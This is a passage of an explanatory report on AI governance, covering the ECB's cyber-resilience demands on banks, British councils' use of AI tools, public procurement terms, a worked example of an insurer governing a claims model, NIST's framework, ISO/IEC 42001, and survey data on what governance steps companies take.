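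These demands can reach companies that the ECB does not supervise. Buch suggested that banks write faster repairs into their contracts with software suppliers. A bank whose contract gives a supplier 30 days to fix a serious flaw would have to renegotiate to follow this suggestion, and the supplier might then speed up repairs for its other customers too.

The ECB did this under an existing law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022, which covers financial firms' computer systems, so it did not need a new AI law. It also postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to give banks more time for the work, which suggests it wanted more than a quick document.

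British and American officials preferred a softer approach, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, considered the European warning reasonable but preferred sharing knowledge about vulnerabilities to telling banks what to do. Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve emphasized responsible adoption and lighter supervision of low-risk uses. The ECB had not planned penalties for banks that fell short, but it can compare banks' plans and intervene where it finds weaknesses.

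The ECB does not appear to have published its comparison yet, so outsiders can't tell whether the plans were any good. Bentzien reports in *EZB* that the ECB's annual review in November found weaknesses in cybersecurity, the management of outside suppliers or IT controls at 92% of the 108 banks it covered. This shows why the ECB was concerned but does not measure what the plans achieved. The ECB intends to carry out inspections and simulated attacks from 2027 to 2029, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar*. These should provide better evidence than the plans themselves.

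### What people in British public services told researchers

Local councils deliver many of the public services that the British government hopes to improve with AI. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when national policy reaches these councils. Between June and August 2025 they interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from outside organizations such as charities, for 30 to 45 minutes each. They looked most closely at support for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where councils have strict legal duties.

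National guidance in 2024 told civil servants never to put sensitive or personal data into public AI tools. Participants said some council staff were entering such data anyway, including internal case notes. One estimated that well over a thousand users a month were visiting ChatGPT from a council's network. Another described a policy on responsible use that was full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Many staff had taught themselves to use AI or copied their colleagues.

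A stricter ban would not necessarily help. Several participants thought excessive caution was part of the problem, because staff without an approved tool turned to an unapproved one. In a 2025 consultation by the Local Government Association, only 3% of the councils that responded banned generative AI completely on their devices.

One participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. If she had not checked, the person she was helping might not have received the right care plan. Participants wanted people to keep making such decisions, but a rule requiring human review does not protect anyone if busy staff approve whatever the system produces.

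Participants described a mismatch between the people formally responsible for AI and those with the authority or knowledge to act. Those in special-needs services weren't sure who would be legally responsible if an automated system contributed to a bad decision about a child. A British bank, by contrast, has to settle much of this in writing before anything goes wrong.

Councils differ greatly in how much they can do about these problems. About 2% of local public-sector staff have a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6% across the whole public sector. One participant said best practice was only for councils with enough capacity. Others struggled to show that AI was worth the money, because it saved hours of work but did not reduce the budget. Lyu and colleagues found that some councils were adopting tools because they were anxious about falling behind, without clearly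 assessing the costs and benefits.

Participants also reported some good experiences. Three said that AI had improved their work-life balance, and some thought it could make decisions fairer, since a council can test a system for bias more easily than it can test an employee. Participants also valued councils' formal assessments of how a project affects privacy and equality. These assessments are older than the government's AI principles, and staff completing them answer questions about a specific project instead of being given a general statement of values.

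The 17 interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Lyu and colleagues recruited participants through existing contacts and their recommendations, and describe the results as illustrative. A practitioner, rather than a parent, reported parents' fears that their children's support plans would all look the same. Two participants claimed that 95% of local staff use AI, but the figure seems to come from a survey in which 95% of councils were using or exploring generative AI. Most staff at a council that is exploring AI may never have used it.

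The study is more convincing on why national guidance fails to change daily work. Lyu and colleagues conclude that councils need job-specific training, examples of safe and unsafe use, and simple rules on which data staff may use in which tool. Participants thought councils should build skills before the government made stricter rules binding. That order makes sense for complicated audits, but even a small council could give staff a one-page list of approved tools now.

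### Conditions in public contracts

Public bodies can also set conditions when they buy AI. Since 2021 the NHS in England has assessed digital products against standard criteria for clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. A small company that wants to sell an AI tool to hospitals has to prepare evidence on each of these, even if it doesn't know about the five principles.

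In April 2025 the White House budget office told American federal agencies to include terms in AI contracts that prohibit suppliers from using agencies' non-public data to train commercially available AI without explicit consent. Private customers want similar protection, so a developer has little reason to offer it only to the government. That December the office told agencies to write Trump's order against "woke" AI into contracts for language models, and to obtain documents such as model cards. Suppliers can easily provide the documents, but they may disagree with officials about which answers are politically neutral.

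Britain's purchasing guidance has been less demanding. In March 2024 the Cabinet Office gave public buyers optional questions to ask bidders about whether they had used AI to write their bids or would use it to deliver the service. The Local Government Association has a checklist for councils to use before they buy AI. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues recommended the association's information session on managing the risks.

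A checklist is of limited use when a council has few suppliers to choose from. Lyu and colleagues cite figures that show Microsoft has won public contracts worth over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the second-largest supplier. One interviewee said the few specialist firms that serve councils wanted to add their own AI to existing products and charge for it. Another said councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they asked for changes.

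Some councils have responded by building their own tools, which participants said usually suited local needs better. Most councils lack the staff for this. If they bought AI together and insisted on the same terms, they would have more influence over a large supplier than any of them has alone.

### What regulators would have done without the summits

Banks and hospitals would probably have most of their current duties even if no government had hosted an AI summit. The British regime for senior managers predates the first summit by seven years, and Singapore's principles predate it by five. Buch's letter mentions the ECB's work with the G7 and two international bodies of financial regulators, but no AI summit.

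National agendas had somewhat more influence. Twelve British regulators published AI plans by the same date, probably because ministers had asked them to. But the ministers were carrying out the white paper, not the Bletchley Declaration, and the plans mostly explained rules that firms already had to follow.

Britain's agenda may have had a larger effect on what regulators chose not to do. Since 2022 the government had asked them to avoid new burdens, which gave the FCA a reason not to write AI guidelines like Singapore's. The FCA might have made the same choice anyway, because most firms told it the existing rules were sufficient.

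The summits' most plausible contribution was indirect. Buch referred banks to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has also issued warnings based on tests by the AI Security Institute. The Bletchley summit helped that institute get access to new models, so British testing may have made European supervisors better informed about the threat. But Anthropic itself had announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, which gave the ECB a strong reason to write to the banks even without the institute's tests.

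## What governance steps do ordinary companies take, and what prompts them?

A company that uses AI made by others can govern it in nine steps. It lists its AI systems, sorts them by risk, puts a named person in charge, reviews each system before launch, negotiates terms with suppliers, sets rules for staff, monitors results, handles incidents and reports to the board. Many large companies say publicly that they have an AI strategy or board oversight of AI, but far fewer publish evidence of the more practical steps. When researchers ask what influenced them, companies most often name data-protection law, followed by the EU AI Act and two voluntary standards.

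### How an insurer might govern a claims model

Suppose a car insurer in Wisconsin wants to buy a model that reads accident claims, estimates repair costs and recommends whether to pay. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance asks every insurer for a written AI programme. Its bulletin, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), describes its expectations in detail and relies on existing laws against unfair claims handling and unfair discrimination. NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, published a model bulletin of this kind in December 2023, and roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

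The insurer starts with an inventory of its AI systems, which Wisconsin's examiners can ask to see. Compliance staff ask each department which systems it uses, then record each one's purpose, data and supplier. They may discover tools that nobody approved, such as a chatbot that staff use to write to customers. Without the inventory, the insurer would struggle to work out which decisions a faulty model had affected.

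The insurer then sorts the systems into risk tiers so that staff spend most of their time on the ones that could do the most harm. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) lists five considerations for assigning the tiers, from a presentation at NAIC's August 2026 meeting.

| Consideration | How it applies to the claims model |
|---|---|
| Importance of the decision | High: a customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refuses may not be able to afford repairs |
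| Autonomy | Low if staff decide every claim, high if the model can refuse claims by itself |
| Ability to reconstruct and explain results | Depends on what records the supplier provides |
| How quickly the system can change | Quickly, because the supplier can update it at any time |
| Dependence on other companies | High: the insurer did not build the model and may be unable to test it fully |

This model belongs in the top tier, while a tool that sorts incoming mail could go in the lowest.

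Next, the insurer names an owner for its AI programme, probably the head of claims. Wisconsin's insurance regulator wants senior managers who answer to the board to be responsible for the programme. The owner needs enough authority to block a launch, which a junior data scientist would not have.

Before the launch, staff from the claims, legal and security teams test the model on 1,000 old claims that the supplier did not use to build it. Experienced employees had accepted 900 of these claims, and the model would have refused 45 of the 900, or 5%. It would have refused 24 of the 200 valid claims from customers over 70 (12%) and 21 of the 700 from younger customers (3%). This difference, which could be unfair discrimination, is not visible in the overall rate. The reviewers therefore let the model approve simple claims but require a person to decide every refusal, and they ask the supplier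 to explain the difference. Wisconsin's regulator suggests comparing a model's results with experts' decisions, among other methods.

The insurer is still responsible if a model it bought breaks the law, so it needs the supplier's help. In its bulletin, Wisconsin suggests contract terms that let the insurer audit the supplier or receive audit reports, and that require the supplier to cooperate with investigations. The insurer should also ask for notice of updates, since a new version could make the insurer's earlier tests worthless. Wisconsin recommends such terms only "where appropriate and available", which is realistic because a small insurer may have to accept a large supplier's standard contract. In that case, the insurer could give the model a smaller role or buy another product.

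Claims staff also need rules on what customer data they may enter into AI tools, when to question a recommendation and how to record their reasons. Wisconsin expects insurers to keep training their staff and to tell customers that they are using AI.

NAIC has been developing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions for examiners that covers human review in more detail. Twelve states, including Wisconsin, have tried it, some during scheduled examinations and others as a separate questionnaire, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that under the November draft, examiners should consider whether reviewers have the authority to overrule the AI and are qualified to judge it, and whether records such as override rates show that the review works.

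An override rate can be hard to interpret. If staff approve all 500 refusals that the model recommends in a month, the model may be excellent or the staff may not be checking. The insurer could find out by mixing in a few deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the staff catch.

After launch, the insurer monitors the model for drift, a decline in performance as conditions change. A model trained on older cars, for example, may underestimate the cost of replacing a bumper with built-in sensors. Staff can catch this by comparing the model's estimates with actual repair bills every month. Wisconsin's examiners can ask for evidence that the insurer checks for drift.

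The insurer needs a way to respond if an update makes the model start refusing valid claims. Staff switch the model off, return to processing claims by hand, find the affected customers and pay them. They also record the cause and tell the supplier. State claims law gives the insurer a strong reason to act quickly, and examiners may ask how it learns about incidents at its suppliers.

Finally, the head of claims reports to the board on wrongful refusals, overrides, complaints and incidents. The directors can then ask whether the savings justify the errors. Wisconsin insurers already file an annual statement on how they govern themselves, and the regulator says this statement must cover AI that affects consumers.

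### What NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 add

Wisconsin allows insurers to base this programme on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023. Congress had ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and training. "Map" means working out what a system is for, who it could harm and how. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring. "Manage" means deciding which risks to deal with first and what to do about them. In the insurer's case, ranking the claims model is part of mapping, testing it on old claims is measuring, and requiring a person to decide refusals is managing.

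NIST does not set a pass mark or issue certificates for its framework. A company can choose the parts that suit it and say that it follows the framework, so a customer would have to examine the company's records to find out what it does in practice.

ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to check. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* describes it as the world's first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to run its AI work. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. A company that adopts it must assess its AI systems' risks and effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and fix any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must state which it uses and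 explain why it left out the others.

A company that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body, since ISO does not issue certificates. Auditors first check the company's documents against the standard. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. If the company passes, the auditors normally return every year and fully reassess it after three years.

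Certification applies to the management system and does not show that any particular model is safe or fair. An auditor could confirm that a supplier tests its claims model for discrimination, makes someone responsible for the results and follows up on problems, without measuring how often the model wrongly refuses older customers. The supplier also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. The insurer should therefore check that the certificate includes the product it is buying, and still run its own tests.

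Governments have helped spread both documents without making them compulsory for everyone. Wisconsin accepts NIST's framework as a basis for compliance, and in Texas, following NIST's guidance can help a company defend itself against a claim that it broke the state's AI law. Governments can also change what the guidance covers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

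Buyers spread standards through their contracts and questionnaires. A supplier with 200 corporate customers may prefer getting one certificate to answering 200 sets of questions about its AI governance. IAPP's *Can AI governance catch up to innovation* says that investing in AI governance is becoming a practical requirement for entering a market. This seems plausible for companies that sell to banks and insurers, which are accountable for their suppliers, but less so for a restaurant chain that uses AI to plan shifts.

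### How many companies publish evidence of these steps

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents the first results of the AI Company Data Initiative, which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Researchers collected annual reports, policies and web pages, and used a language model to look for explicit evidence of governance. Staff checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could correct or add to the results, and 14 shared their practices.

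| Evidence of governance | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Additional team or resource for AI governance | 31% |
| AI training for staff | 31%, including 12% with structured training across the company |
| At least one kind of impact assessment | 28% |
| Policy requiring human oversight of AI | 12.4% |
| Formal register of AI models | 2.7% |
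| Way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

About 390 of the companies (13%) said they aligned with a formal AI governance framework. The published study also gives a figure of 28.7% in one place, but its statement that nearly nine in ten companies did not commit to any framework fits the lower figure. Of the companies that named a framework, 53% cited the EU AI Act, 12% NIST's framework and 10% ISO/IEC standards, and some cited more than one. The AI Act is a law, so companies that cite it may only mean that they intend to comply with it.

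Like the scores for developers' promises, these figures exclude anything companies keep private, such as a model inventory that only an insurer's examiners see. But the researchers favoured large companies, which tend to have more formal governance, so the results would probably be lower for a typical small business. About 16% of the largest companies reported independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6% of the smallest.

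Governance also varied by sector. In communications, 34.4% of companies cited a framework, compared with 24.1% in finance and only 2.9% in energy. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO attribute the higher figures in communications and finance to heavier use of AI and closer scrutiny. Their explanation is reasonable, but we can't tell from sector averages which of the two matters more.

### Which laws and standards companies say influenced them

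*State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, gives a more direct view of companies' motives. About 500 organizations responded between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk management or investment decisions, or had expertise in them. None of the responses came from China.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts the share of surveyed organizations "influenced by AI regulations in responsible AI decision-making". It labels the two most recent survey rounds 2024 and 2025. Respondents could name more than one influence.

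| Influence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not offered | 36% |
| NIST's framework | Not offered | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| Other | 7% | 4% |
| None, or no change | 17% | 12% |

The share of organizations that named no influence fell by five points, but rules did not necessarily become more influential. The 2024 survey did not yet list NIST's framework as an answer, so a company that followed only that framework would have had to answer "other" or "none".

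A third of McKinsey's respondents said NIST's framework had influenced their organizations, while only about 1.5% of the companies in the AI Company Data Initiative publicly stated that they align with it. McKinsey surveyed people who work on AI governance, who probably knew more about governance than most managers, and a framework can influence a company that never mentions it in public. The share of companies that meaningfully use the framework probably lies between the two figures.

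No AI summit appears among the charted answers. Respondents with a summit in mind could have chosen "other", but only 4% did. However, people asked about regulations are unlikely to mention a diplomatic meeting, even one that mattered to them. The survey therefore provides no evidence that summits influenced these companies, but it was poorly suited to finding any.

GDPR, the OECD principles and NIST's framework all existed before the Bletchley summit, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. ISO/IEC 42001 came out a month after Bletchley, but its drafters had begun work well before then. A summit could not have started any of them, although it might have encouraged more companies to use them. Summits might also have affected companies through their AI suppliers or regulators, and the manager answering the survey might not know.

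National agendas are easier to find in the answers, since the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the US executive order all came from governments. But the answers from the 21% who named an executive order are difficult to interpret, because Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI almost a year before McKinsey's latest survey. They may have meant Biden's order or one of Trump's, or they may have been describing a practice they began under Biden's.

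### Privacy law, customers, insurers and past incidents

Of the possible reasons for companies' governance steps, data-protection law has the strongest evidence. GDPR was the most common answer in both years. In the AI Company Data Initiative, 18% of companies reported data-protection impact assessments, compared with 7% for human rights and 5% for ethics. GDPR has required such assessments for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018, which means many companies could extend a procedure they already had. Information security teams, which often cover privacy, were also the most common owners of AI governance in McKinsey's survey, at 21%. But some companies may have chosen these teams for convenience rather than because privacy law prompted them to govern AI.

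Customers may be just as important, but McKinsey asked only about the influence of laws and standards. A company that named ISO/IEC 42001 might have adopted it because a customer insisted. When asked separately about the effects of their AI policies, 30% of respondents reported greater customer trust. That is a reason to keep a policy, but it doesn't show why companies first adopted one.

Business insurers could also push companies to improve their AI governance by asking about AI controls before offering cover, charging careless companies more or refusing to cover some AI risks. According to Mondaq, the insurance industry is still deciding how far to cover such risks, so this pressure may grow. There is little evidence yet that this pressure explains companies' existing policies.

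Companies' own AI incidents can't explain most of the change. Only 8% of the organizations McKinsey surveyed reported an incident in either year, while the share with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. Incidents at other companies may have had more effect, since managers can learn from those too. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before.

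McKinsey suggests that companies are adopting these practices more for their business value and less for compliance, partly because some rules have become less influential. Its own survey only weakly supports this. GDPR and the OECD principles lost influence, but the AI Act gained slightly, and fewer organizations said that no rules had influenced them. Commercial motives probably matter, but companies often have several reasons at once. The Wisconsin insurer, for example, could test its claims model to satisfy the regulator and find that the testing also prevents expensive mistakes.

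### Do the policies change decisions?

Companies can adopt an AI policy without changing how they use AI. In the AI Company Data Initiative, 836 companies reported some kind of impact assessment, but only about 240 of them reported a policy on human oversight. The others may have found risks without deciding who should step in, or may have a policy they did not publish.

McKinsey's respondents were also more likely to consider a risk relevant than to be working on it. Inaccuracy had the smallest gap of the three risks compared here, with 74% considering it relevant and 71% actively reducing it. For AI systems acting in unintended ways, the figures were 44% and 29%. For fairness they were 30% and 22%, and the share working on fairness had fallen by seven percentage points in a year. Companies seem to work hardest on errors that hurt their own business, much as chemical companies did more to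 prevent accidents than pollution.

Putting someone clearly in charge of responsible AI may help companies develop their governance practices. Organizations with a clear owner averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those without one. But companies that take AI governance seriously are more likely to appoint an owner, which may explain part of the gap. The scale also measures what practices a company has, not whether they prevent harm.

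A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced the number of incidents, 16% said the policies had slowed product launches, and 20% saw no significant impact. A delay can mean that reviewers found something worth fixing or that the paperwork was slow. All of these answers came from people who may have helped write the policies.

A council of Indigenous advisers at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS helped raise concerns that AI-generated images of Indigenous people could be inaccurate or offensive. TELUS then publicly promised not to use AI to create such images. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO did not independently verify the company's account, but the promise is specific enough for outsiders to notice if TELUS breaks it.

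Regulators can look for similar evidence inside companies. Under NAIC's November draft, insurance examiners would ask for documents that support what managers say, including records showing that reviewers overrule the AI in practice. NAIC also made some concessions to the industry in the draft, including dropping a question about whether insurers test for "proxy relationships", in which a model uses an apparently neutral fact, such as a postal code, as a stand-in for something like race. An insurer could therefore produce complete records of its human reviews without being asked about one of the main ways its model might discriminate.

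Neither McKinsey nor the AI Company Data Initiative reports how many companies have cancelled, restricted or withdrawn an AI system because of their own policies. That number would be better evidence of whether governance affects decisions than the number of companies with a policy.
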